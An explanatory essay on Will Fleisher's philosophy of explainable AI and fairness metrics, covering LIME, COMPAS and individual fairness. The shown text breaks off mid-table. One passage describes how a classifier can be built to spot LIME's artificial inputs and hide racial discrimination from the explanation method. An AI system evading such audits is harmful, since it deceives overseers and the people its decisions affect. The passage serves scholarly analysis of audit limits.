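# Will Fleisher on what explanation methods and fairness metrics can and cannot deliver

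## What explanation methods and fairness metrics compute

Will Fleisher is a philosopher at Georgetown University who works on epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Much of his work on AI concerns two kinds of tools computer scientists built to check automated decisions. Explanation methods identify which facts about a loan applicant or a defendant led to a system's output. Fairness metrics test whether a system's outputs treat individuals or groups alike in a precisely defined sense. Fleisher defends explanation methods against critics who think they yield only plausible stories, and he denies that any fairness metric defines fairness.

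Fleisher came to the subject from epistemology. According to his 2026 curriculum vitae, he earned his doctorate from Rutgers in 2018 with a dissertation on endorsement and inquiry, written under the epistemologists Ernest Sosa and Branden Fitelson. After a fellowship at Washington University in St. Louis, he spent two years in the computer science college at Northeastern University. Since August 2022 he has been an assistant professor of philosophy at Georgetown and a research assistant professor in its Center for Digital Ethics.

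Three of Fleisher's papers matter most here. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough to make a system fair. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) defends explanation methods. *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, which his 2026 curriculum vitae lists as forthcoming in *Ergo*, proposes that passing or failing a fairness metric is at most evidence about fairness. His co-written technical work includes RAWLSNET (2021), which alters a type of probabilistic model to encode John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, and a 2025 paper on making disease prediction fairer to under-represented subgroups.

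No single paper states a combined view of explanation and fairness, so any larger account of how the two kinds of tool fit together comes from comparing the papers. The 2022 paper mostly mentions fairness in passing. For example, Fleisher says an explanation method could expose a loan system that gives heavy weight to race or gender.

### Classifiers and black boxes

People use explanation methods and fairness metrics mostly to check classifiers, which are systems that label inputs. A classifier might label a photograph "cat" or "not cat", or a loan application "likely to default" or "unlikely to default". Computer scientists also call a classifier a model because it is supposed to represent a real relationship, such as the one between a person's income and their chance of repaying a loan.

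Fleisher's main example of a hard-to-understand classifier is the deep neural network, which consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends its own signal if the total exceeds a threshold. A training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them when the network mislabels examples. Large networks can have hundreds of billions of connections.

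A black box is an AI system whose workings are opaque to the people it affects, and often to its developers too. Fleisher follows Jenna Burrell (2016) in classifying opacity by its source. One source is secrecy, as with COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. When the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS in 2016, the program's maker, Northpointe, described the basics of its formula, which included education levels and whether a defendant had a job, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

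Lack of technical knowledge is another source of opacity. Publishing a system's code would end the secrecy but would not solve this problem. Even a fairly simple program with published code is opaque to a defendant who cannot read code, and some systems are too complex for even experts to understand. The programmers of a neural network know how its units work, how they connect and what procedure set the weights. But they may not know why it gives the answers it does, because they often cannot tell what any one unit or layer contributes.

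Whether a system is opaque therefore depends on who is trying to understand it. The relevant people, whom Fleisher calls stakeholders, are those who develop the system, deploy it or are affected by its decisions. One way to help them is to use a simpler model. If developers believe that would lose too much accuracy, they can keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation method, which explains outputs after the fact without changing the system. Such a method builds a second, simpler model, called the explanation model, to approximate the black box.

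### LIME on a loan application

LIME is the post hoc method Fleisher returns to throughout the 2022 paper. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (Fleisher's paper has "Linear" instead of "Local"), in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only a way to submit inputs to the black box and read its outputs, without access to its inside.

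Suppose a bank's neural network turns down an applicant with a salary of $48,000, debts of $30,000 and a middling credit score. (The figures are invented; Fleisher uses the same kind of case without numbers.) LIME first perturbs the input by generating many altered copies of the application. One copy has a salary of $52,000 and the same debts, another has no debts, and a third has a better credit score and a lower salary. (LIME perturbs text by deleting words and photographs by greying out patches.) LIME then runs each altered copy through the bank's network and records the copy and the network's output in a table.

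Not every row of that table counts equally. LIME weights each altered copy z by its closeness to the real application x, and Ribeiro and colleagues use the formula

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. A copy at a distance of half σ gets a weight of about 0.78. At twice σ the weight drops to about 0.02, so an imaginary applicant with a salary of $400,000 has almost no influence on the explanation.

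Next comes the explanation model itself, a linear equation that multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. LIME picks the coefficients that make the weighted error as small as possible. With f for the black box and g for the linear model, that error is the sum over all the copies of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

In the original notation, g works on a simplified version of each input, such as a list of which words are present. The equation may use at most K features, because people learn little from an equation with a thousand terms. LIME selects K features with a standard statistical technique and then fits their coefficients.

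The last step is the report, which for the rejected applicant might be a bar chart with a long bar for debt pointing towards denial, a shorter bar for credit score in the same direction, and a small bar for salary pointing towards approval. A loan officer or the applicant reads the chart and infers that debt weighed most heavily in the network's decision. But the bars come from the linear equation, and Fleisher and the critics who say that post hoc methods rationalize disagree about whether the equation supports that inference about the network.

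Some of the information LIME provides is clearly useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94% of test messages correctly. For one message, LIME's explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's high accuracy depended on a coincidental pattern in the data, which a developer would have had no reason to suspect from the accuracy figure alone.

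Its inventors also acknowledged that it can fail. A linear equation fits a curved function well only over a short stretch, and if the black box is sharply non-linear even close to the input, there may be no good linear approximation. The choice of features can also rule out an explanation. For example, if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of important patches will reveal that. Users can check the fit by measuring faithfulness, which is how often the explanation model and the black box give the same output on the altered copies. High faithfulness on those copies holds only for applications resembling this one, and a feature that mattered here may hardly matter for an applicant with different finances.

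### COMPAS and the group metrics

Fairness metrics require even less access to a system than LIME does. To apply the most common ones, an auditor needs only the system's outputs, a record of what later happened, and each person's social group. This is why ProPublica could test COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 using up to 137 pieces of information. Judges receive the score as advice when deciding on pretrial detention and sentencing.

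ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the procedure. The reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated every score of 5 or more as "higher risk", whereas Fleisher's paper counts only scores above 5. The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants, which can be used to calculate the base rates (the share of each group that has the predicted property).

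| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
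| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% |

COMPAS was wrong about the two groups at similar overall rates, roughly 36% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants on these counts. The kinds of error differed. A false positive, in this setting, is a defendant with a higher-risk score and no new arrest. The false positive rate divides the number of such people by everyone who had no new arrest:

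FPR = FP / (FP + TN).

The false positive rate was 805 / (805 + 990), or 44.85%, for Black defendants and 349 / (349 + 1,139), or 23.45%, for white defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have been scored as higher risk. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the ratio rose to about three to one. ProPublica's complaint implicitly relies on false positive rate parity, which requires this rate to be equal across groups.

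Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. As Fleisher recounts the dispute, the company and some independent researchers preferred calibration by group. This metric starts from the score. Take everyone with a 7 and ask what share went on to have a new arrest; the share should be the same for Black and white defendants, and likewise for every other score. In symbols,

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 0),

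where Y = 1 means that the person has the predicted property, S is the score and G marks group membership. The share need not be 70% for a score of 7. It only has to match, so that a judge who sees a 7 can read it the same way whoever the defendant is. If a 7 went with a higher risk of rearrest for one group than for another, judges could make predictable mistakes about both.

ProPublica's figures give only a rough idea of how well COMPAS meets calibration by group, because they combine six scores and calibration applies to each score separately. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. These similar rates show why Northpointe could defend its product with some confidence.

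ProPublica and Northpointe were both counting the same 805 Black defendants, who had higher-risk scores but no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest. Northpointe's kind of test divides it by the 2,174 Black defendants with higher-risk scores, which gives 37%. The two sides could disagree without either making an arithmetic error, and with base rates this far apart, no realistic score could have satisfied both metrics.

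*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a flaw in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1%, compared with a corrected figure of 36.2%. The base rates in the table are therefore too high, and the flaw also affects the 63% and 59% figures. It has little effect on false positive rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

### Individual fairness

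False positive rate parity and calibration by group are both group fairness metrics, which compare a statistic between groups and don't assess how any particular person is treated. Some computer scientists consider this a defect. For example, a college could vet its white applicants carefully and then fill a proportionate number of places by choosing Black applicants at random. The admission rates would match, but a hard-working Black applicant who was rejected would have an obvious complaint.

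Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012 to catch cases like this one. It requires that similar individuals be treated similarly, and it makes the idea exact with two distance measures. The similarity metric, d, says how alike two individuals are for the task at hand. The other measure, D, says how far apart the system's treatment of them is, where "treatment" means the probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes. If M is the system and x and y are any two people, then

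D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The difference in how two people are treated must be no greater than the difference between them. This sets a maximum difference in treatment but no minimum, so a system that treats very different people identically does not violate it.

Fleisher illustrates the condition with two college applicants, x and y, who have similar grades and test scores and went to the same high school. y comes from a less wealthy family, but the similarity metric leaves out family wealth and puts them only .01 apart. The system scores x at .9 and y at .7, perhaps because it learned from past admissions decisions that favoured wealth. If the scores are chances of admission, the treatment distance is .2, which is twenty times what the condition allows, so the system fails.

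The arithmetic in this example depends on the .01, which depends on someone's judgment that family wealth should not count. If the metric had counted family wealth, the same two scores might have passed.

LIME has a similar gap between what it calculates and what people want to know. The rejected applicant's bar chart correctly describes a linear equation, but the applicant wants to know about the bank. The figures of 44.85% and 23.45% correctly describe a table of arrests, but a defendant in Broward County wants to know whether the court is using a fair system. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025), argues that fairness statistics like these usually have only a "nebulous" connection, if any, to what happens in people's lives. Fleisher is more hopeful about both kinds of tool, but he also has to explain what their output entitles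 anyone to conclude.

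## How an inaccurate explanation model can still give understanding

Fleisher uses the idea of understanding to defend explanation methods, because philosophers of science already have detailed accounts of how people come to understand things too complicated to describe accurately.

Fleisher takes his working definition of understanding mostly from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. An explanation of a fact is information about the causal patterns that bear on why it is so. A person understands why it is so if they accept the explanation and can use the causal information in it. In the sense used here, X causes Y if changing X while leaving other variables alone changes Y in a regular way across a range of circumstances. So an applicant understands a decision to some degree if they accept that debt drove it and can work out that paying off $5,000 would probably have reversed it. Being able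 only to repeat the word "debt" would not be enough to meet this definition. Fleisher treats meeting the definition as sufficient for understanding, but leaves room for other ways to understand.

He then defines the field's contested terms. A system is interpretable for a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it well enough. It is explainable to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with an explanation method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the system made its decision.

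### The rationalization objection

Critics deny that post hoc explanation methods give this kind of understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that "Explanations must be wrong", because if an explanation model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. The philosopher Páez quotes this argument in *Axe the X in XAI*. Rudin also holds that simple models are often about as accurate as black boxes, and Fleisher agrees that where they are, developers have strong reason to use them.

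In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues made a related criticism of explainable AI in medicine. They called its apparent advantage "fool's gold" because rationales generated after a prediction need not be the actual reasons for it, or even be causally connected to it. They argued that this leaves doctors with "ersatz understanding".

Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and restates it as an argument with three premises:

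1. The explanation model computes a different function from the black box.
2. The explanation model is imperfectly faithful, so its outputs sometimes differ from the black box's.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant degree of understanding.

It follows that post hoc explanations give no significant understanding. The critics go further and call the understanding fake. Fleisher chose the weaker conclusion because it is easier to defend and would still discredit the methods. He accepts the first two premises, since LIME's linear equation is nothing like the network and simplifying a model causes some mismatch in outputs. He rejects the third because scientists routinely learn from models with both faults.

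### Gas molecules and vampire bats

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T through a constant R:

PV = nRT.

The model behind it treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation corrects for both assumptions with two constants, a and b, that differ from gas to gas:

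(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures within half a percent of each other. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law's pressure is about 25% higher. So the ideal gas law misdescribes how gases work and gets some predictions badly wrong. The objection to LIME rests on the same two faults. Yet a student who learns the law understands something new about gases, and physicists know roughly where it stops working.

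Philosophers call this kind of deliberate misrepresentation an idealization. Fleisher's second example, which he takes from Potochnik, is more extreme. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. It is not obvious how natural selection could favour this sharing. In 1984 the biologist Gerald Wilkinson modelled it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better in any single round by refusing to help, but two players who return each other's favours both do better over many rounds. The model assumes that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinitely large population.

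All of those assumptions are false, and sexual reproduction and population size do affect how bats evolve. Potochnik argues that the model needs the false assumptions anyway, because they remove the effects of genetic shuffling and chance, which would otherwise hide the long-run benefit of returning favours.

### Three signs of idealization in LIME

A false model can also just be a bad model. Fleisher names three benefits of idealizations and treats them as signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization and not a mistake. He finds all three in LIME.

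The first is simplification. A person could compute a LIME equation with pen and paper, which nobody could do with a deep network. Fleisher admits that this is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can write down a simple and obviously false model.

Another sign is flagging, which means setting a factor to an obviously false value to show that it makes no difference. The gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero to show that physicists can ignore them under ordinary conditions. LIME similarly gives most features a weight of zero, or greys out most of a photograph. Fleisher's example is a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies. LIME's output greyed out the animals and left the snow, because the classifier was using snow as a proxy for wolves. The linear equation behind that output described the network's workings poorly, but it gave developers a causal claim they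 could test by putting a husky in the snow.

Flagging works less well for a loan applicant. Fleisher says flagging depends on a competent user who recognizes the false value at once. A physicist knows that molecules interact, but an applicant who sees no bar for salary cannot tell whether salary was irrelevant or was omitted to keep the chart short.

The last sign is a focus on a specific causal pattern, even when this hides other real causes, as in the bat model. LIME measures the effect of small changes to an application and ignores large ones. If cutting an applicant's debt by $2,000 would make no difference but clearing all of it would win the loan, LIME may rate debt as unimportant. Fleisher defends this focus, arguing that stakeholders usually care about small changes, which people are more likely to be able to make.

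If he is right, a model can have both faults in the third premise and still give significant understanding, so the objection fails as an argument against explanation methods in general. A particular LIME chart may still fail to give understanding. Fleisher says people should judge explanation models as they judge scientific ones, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases, and he concedes that many current uses may not meet that standard.

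### When explanation methods disagree

He makes this concession mainly because different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Two, LIME and KernelSHAP, work by altering inputs. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features. The other four use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input.

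One test used a neural network trained to predict, from seven features such as age, race and number of prior crimes, whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk. Krishna and colleagues ranked the features by importance under each explanation method and compared the rankings using a correlation that runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for multiple defendants. The methods agreed somewhat more on which features belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three.

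Agreement between explanation methods depended heavily on the kind of data. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of about 0.90, while two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

The study is often cited for finding that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or don't know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method; five didn't know how to resolve them; and two used another measure, such as faithfulness.

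Some of these disagreements may not be real conflicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, traces many of them to hidden choices, such as what a method compares the input with. Suppose our applicant owes $30,000 and the bank's average applicant owes $45,000. A method that compares the applicant with the average will show debt counting towards approval, while one that measures the effect of slightly more debt will show it counting towards denial. Both charts can be correct, which fits Fleisher's view that different idealized models can pick out different causal patterns. But an applicant who gets only one chart, with no note of the comparison behind it, could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

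Hidden choices cannot excuse a method that gives different explanations for the same input. LIME can do this because it alters copies of the input at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that rerunning LIME changed its ranking of features more than converting one feature from exact numbers into ranges did. But the rankings barely changed in either case, and the experiment covered only one dataset and one family of models.

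Another response is to change the black box. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might produce systems that are easier to approximate, but the methods can agree and all be wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the field's problems are fundamental and call for a different approach to transparency. It lists a conflict between accuracy and understandability as one of the root causes. Fleisher also accepts that conflict, but he doesn't think it rules out understanding.

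### Sullivan's test

Deliberate deception is a harder case for the three signs. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a classifier can be built so that LIME and SHAP miss its most important feature. Such an attack can exploit the altered copies, which often look unlike real data. A lender's system could discriminate by race on real applications and switch to a harmless rule whenever an application looked artificial. The resulting LIME model would be simple, give race a weight of zero and focus on a single pattern. It would show all three signs but wrongly indicate that race had no effect on the lender's real decisions. Fleisher could reply that the signs count only in favour of a model that is otherwise well supported, but then the case for the model would rest mostly on that other support.

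In *SIDEs*, the philosopher Sullivan (2024) offers a way to test for that support. She accepts that explanation models are idealizations, but says that Fleisher argues "on the level of ideals" and does not ask whether particular methods succeed. In her framework, we ask what an explanation is for, what kind of idealization suits that purpose, whether the method passes a concrete test, and whether users can tell what has been distorted. As a working hypothesis, she treats LIME and SHAP as attempts at minimalist idealization, which distorts only factors that make no difference to the outcome.

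One of her candidate tests, "map", requires the explanation model e and the black box b to give the same output for every input: b(x) = e(x). Existing methods fail it. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, the best one reached only about 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. "Elimination" is more closely related to what an applicant wants to know. Take any set Y of features that the explanation marks as irrelevant, remove it from the full set of features X, and check that the black box's decision stays the same:

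b(X − Y) = b(X).

Sullivan knows of no experiment that captures this rule. She still concludes that LIME and SHAP are at serious risk of failing as idealizations, because they agree imperfectly with black boxes and are easy to manipulate.

Elimination checks whether the features with a weight of zero really make no difference, which Fleisher's account of flagging does not. It could also expose the discriminating lender, provided that the edited application still looked genuine to the system. But to "remove" a salary, a tester has to put something in its place, and the result may depend on what they choose. Elimination also can't settle every disagreement between explanations. If a network rejects anyone with either high debt or a poor credit score, and an applicant has both, one explanation might cite only the debt and another only the credit score. Both would pass, since removing either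 feature alone leaves the decision unchanged.

The test also fits only part of Fleisher's theory. Minimalist idealization forbids distorting real difference-makers, but his third sign allows such distortion, as in the bat model. A LIME model that ignored the effect of clearing all of an applicant's debt could give understanding on Fleisher's account but fail the elimination test. Sullivan suggests that methods that fail the minimalist standard might work better in combination, as when chemists use two models of molecular bonds with incompatible assumptions. She adds that nobody has yet worked out how to weigh conflicting explanations, and that showing people several at once may only confuse them.

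Fleisher's argument can be extended to the simplified replacement models that researchers used in 2025 and 2026 to study language models, though his 2022 paper does not discuss them. A replacement model could also be inaccurate and still informative. But matching a language model's outputs would be weaker evidence that the replacement is right if it is meant to represent the language model's internal steps, and not just which inputs matter.

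### Páez and Zednik on what people need to understand

Andrés Páez, of the Universidad de los Andes, agrees with Fleisher that understanding should be the goal and that it can come from partly false models. Unlike Fleisher, he argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that people can't understand one decision without understanding the system that made it. He says that changing a few inputs and watching the output gives people only weak generalizations, and that real what-if reasoning requires some knowledge of how the whole model works.

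Some evidence supports Páez. He cites a 2020 experiment in which maps of the parts of an image that mattered to a network's output gave people very limited help in predicting its output for new images. In a 2021 study, people who saw only examples of how a different input would have changed a system's advice predicted its advice in new situations no better than people who saw no explanation. Since Fleisher defines understanding partly as an ability to use causal information, these results count against some local methods by his own standard. But people in the 2021 study who received general rules were no better at predicting new advice either, although they got better at identifying the decisive factor.

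Páez prefers what he calls toy surrogate models, such as a small decision tree that approximates a whole black box. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, he denies that these are idealizations in either of two standard senses. He argues that they aren't temporary simplifications, because restoring all the missing detail would just recreate the black box. They also don't isolate the true difference-makers, because many equally accurate surrogates can use different features, and he sees no known ground truth for choosing among them. He concludes that their value lies in helping people use and manipulate the system.

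Páez doesn't name Fleisher in that paper, but the second point would cast doubt on the claim that LIME finds real causes. The point seems too strong for a method that can query the black box directly. Two surrogate models might fit past loan decisions equally well, one using income and the other using postcode, but a tester can change only the postcode and see whether the network's output changes.

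Páez's proposal to replace "explainable AI" with "understandable AI" is less of a challenge. He argues that scientific explanations, as philosophers have traditionally defined them, must be true, and that explanations of black boxes generally can't meet that condition. Fleisher defines explanation more loosely, as an act of communication, so this part of their disagreement is largely about what the word "explanation" means.

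In a 2021 paper, as Páez describes it, the philosopher Carlos Zednik asks what questions different stakeholders are likely to raise and what information would answer them. A developer may want to fix errors, an auditor to check for unlawful criteria, and a patient to learn how to lower their risk. Fleisher's definitions also depend on the stakeholder, but his defence of LIME is mostly about one question, why the system made a particular decision. An explanation that answers that question well may be of little use to the auditor.

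### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A person who is denied a loan or loses their freedom is also owed a justification, meaning the moral reasons for the decision. Fleisher says a justification has to be accurate as well as understandable. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, but the network relied on something else, the bank has not respected the applicant's right to an explanation.

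Fleisher says that aiming for genuine understanding ensures that a justification is accurate, but he also says that genuine understanding can come from a partly false model. These claims seem to conflict, and the natural way to reconcile them is to separate the model from the claims people draw from it. The ideal gas model falsely assumes that molecules don't interact, but it still supports the true claim that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure. Likewise, a false linear equation can support a true claim that the applicant's debt made the difference to the decision.

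That works for flagging, as long as the features with a weight of zero really are irrelevant. Focus is more of a problem because it can hide real reasons. Fleisher defends LIME's attention to small changes partly because they make useful advice, but Sullivan points out that advice on how to get a better result can differ from an account of why the decision happened. If race was the biggest factor, advice about what the applicant should change can't reveal that. A chart could therefore give an applicant some understanding but be too selective to justify the decision. Fleisher's paper does not set a separate, stricter standard for justification.

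The bank also claims in its statement that low income indicates a risk of default. LIME can't test this claim because it compares one model with another, not with the world. In earlier work, Sullivan called this kind of gap "link uncertainty". According to Páez, she argues that an opaque system can help people understand a phenomenon only if scientific evidence supports the link between the two. The bank would need data on who repays their loans, which no explanation of its network can provide.

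Even if both claims are established, the bank would still have to show that income is a fair basis for refusing someone a loan. Fleisher thinks explanation methods can help by revealing when a decision has no good justification, which may give the person grounds to seek a remedy.

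## Why no fairness metric defines fairness

Passing a fairness metric would clear a bank accused of refusing loans unfairly only if the metric defined fairness, meaning that every system that passes is fair and every fair system passes. One unfair system that passes, or one fair system that fails, is enough to refute the definition. Philosophers have found cases of both kinds.

### Treating everyone equally badly

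Fleisher began with individual fairness, whose supporters present it as the correct definition. Dwork and colleagues wrote that they "capture fairness" with the principle of treating similar people similarly.

Fleisher imagines a college admissions system that recommends rejecting everybody. The difference in treatment between any two applicants is zero, which can't exceed the distance between them, so the system passes the test whatever the similarity metric. Yet applicants who would have done well at college have a good complaint. Fleisher also imagines a risk score like COMPAS that passes the test. If its makers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason, it still passes, because the gaps between people haven't changed.

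A defender might say that these systems are unjust, or simply bad, but not unfair. Fleisher replies that on John Rawls's influential view justice is fairness, and that on many accounts fair treatment has to be justifiable to the person treated. He adds that nobody would feel a need to correct a rejected applicant who called the decision unfair. His best reply is that even if the defender is right about the word, developers have less reason to put individual fairness ahead of other tests if "fairness" is so narrow that it permits plainly wrong decisions.

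Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, describes a manipulation that avoids the argument about words. Suppose a fair system scores job applicants out of 100. An attacker leaves scores below 60 alone, subtracts 20 points from every score above 70, and reverses the order of the scores in between, so that 60 stays at 60, 65 becomes 55 and 70 becomes 50. Räz proves that this kind of change never moves two people's scores further apart, so the system still satisfies individual fairness. But an employer who hires everyone with at least 58 points will now hire the applicant who deserved 61 and reject the one who deserved 65. If most applicants between 60 and 70 belong to one group, the employer will hire that group's weaker candidates and can later hold their poor record against the group.

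### Where the similarity metric comes from

Individual fairness also needs a similarity metric, and researchers have struggled to find suitable ones. Several teams have tried to learn the metric from human judges, who say how alike two people are or whether a system treated them fairly. The researchers hope that errors will cancel out across many judges.

Fleisher objects that averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. Suppose two applicants are really .10 apart. If a hundred judges make random errors, their average estimate will be close to .10. If they all unknowingly add .05 because one applicant has a foreign-sounding name, the average will be close to .15, and recruiting more judges won't help. The metric will then permit a larger gap in treatment than it should.

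Fleisher acknowledges that moral philosophers also rely on human judgment, but they check their intuitions against principles and theories. He wants researchers to supplement the judges with group metrics, which can reveal bias that is visible only across many decisions. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much bias is unconscious, but deliberate bias that judges conceal would distort a metric based on their judgments just as badly.

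Even unbiased judges would need to know which similarities matter. Fleisher compares two universities. At one, a system learns from past decisions that favoured white applicants. It predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. At the other, the system learns from decisions that added points to Black applicants' SAT scores to make up for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both systems take race into account, and for each one a designer could build a similarity metric that it passes. The second university's metric would treat a white applicant with a score of 1400 as similar to a Black applicant with 1250.

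Fleisher thinks the first university's policy is clearly worse, even for readers who doubt that affirmative action is permissible. The idea of similarity does not explain why. Designers must have a view about which uses of race are fair before they can build the metric, so individual fairness is circular as a definition. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, notes that critics have long made the same objection to Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike, calling it "empty."

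A defender can answer that the metric is still useful because it combines many moral judgments and applies them consistently. Fleisher finds this answer promising. It would make individual fairness useful without making it a definition of fairness, but it works only if the judgments can be combined.

### Bridget, Claire and 20 SAT points

According to Fleisher, values are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Suppose an admissions committee cares about several values, including intellectual achievement, community and diversity. Bridget and Claire both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, which improves her application, but the committee could reasonably remain undecided. If the two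 had been exactly equal before, any improvement would have broken the tie.

To show that this rules out a similarity metric, Fleisher adds an ideal applicant, Alice, and measures everyone's distance from her. With A for Alice, B for Bridget, C for Claire and C+ for Claire with her new score, he gets:

- d(A, B) = d(A, C), because the committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire;
- d(A, B) = d(A, C+), because it still can't choose after the retake;
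- d(A, C+) < d(A, C), because the new score brings Claire closer to the ideal.

The first two lines imply that d(A, C+) equals d(A, C), which contradicts the third.

The problem is the step from "no preference" to "equal distance". Fleisher's example shows that a committee can be unable to choose between two applicants who are not equally good. A defender could therefore reject the first two lines and, without contradiction, put Claire at a distance of .20 from Alice, Bridget at .195, and Claire with her new score at .19.

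A weaker version of the argument still holds. Under the new numbers, Bridget ranks above the old Claire and below the new one, but the committee made neither judgment. Changing Bridget's number doesn't help, because any number will place her above or below at least one version of Claire. Designers can build a metric for this case, but it will include comparisons that the committee's values don't support.

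How much that matters depends on the case. If the improvement is only 20 SAT points, the unsupported differences may be tiny, and an auditor could check whether the system passes under several reasonable metrics. If the committee would still be undecided after a 200-point improvement, those metrics could differ a lot, and so could their results.

Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, which can leave some pairs of people unranked. He worries that such a ranking would have to treat Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied, but it could rank the new Claire above the old one and leave Bridget unranked against either. His more serious worry is that a ranking doesn't measure how far apart people are, so it can't determine how large a difference in treatment is too large.

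### Why the group metrics conflict

Group metrics don't need a similarity metric. Their main problem is that they conflict with one another. For example, a hypothetical risk score might rate defendants in two groups of 100 as either high or low risk. In each group, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score are arrested again, so the score satisfies calibration by group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
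|---|---|---|
| Base rate of new arrest | 50% | 30% |
| High score, new arrest | 45 | 15 |
| High score, no new arrest | 30 | 10 |
| Low score, new arrest | 5 | 15 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 20 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30/50 = 60% | 10/70 = 14% |

Group 1 has more new arrests, so a calibrated score has to put more people from Group 1 in the high category. Four in ten of those people will have no new arrest. Group 1 therefore has more false positives and fewer people without a new arrest, which makes its false positive rate higher.

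Suppose the court lowers enough of Group 1's high scores, chosen at random, to bring the group's false positive rate down to 14%. About 57 people move to the low category, and 34 of them have a new arrest. People with low scores now have a 48% chance of a new arrest in Group 1 and a 20% chance in Group 2, so the score is no longer calibrated.

Fleisher's claim that no score can satisfy both metrics when base rates differ is slightly too strong. A score with many possible values can be calibrated and still have matching false positive rates at one cut-off, if it separates risky from safe people much better in one group than in the other. The theorems behind his claim use stricter conditions. In one of them, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a calibrated score can't also give both groups the same average score among people who have the predicted property and the same average among those who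 lack it, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Real systems rarely meet either condition, so if fair prediction is possible at all, these requirements can't all be necessary for it.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the metrics are not requirements of fairness, unlike scholars who conclude that fair prediction is impossible. In his example, people receive coins at random and then go at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A system reads the label, reports that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above .5.

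Room A has 12 people with coins at .75 and 8 with coins at .125. Room B has 10 people with coins at .6 and 10 with coins at .4. If the coins land exactly in line with their labels, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
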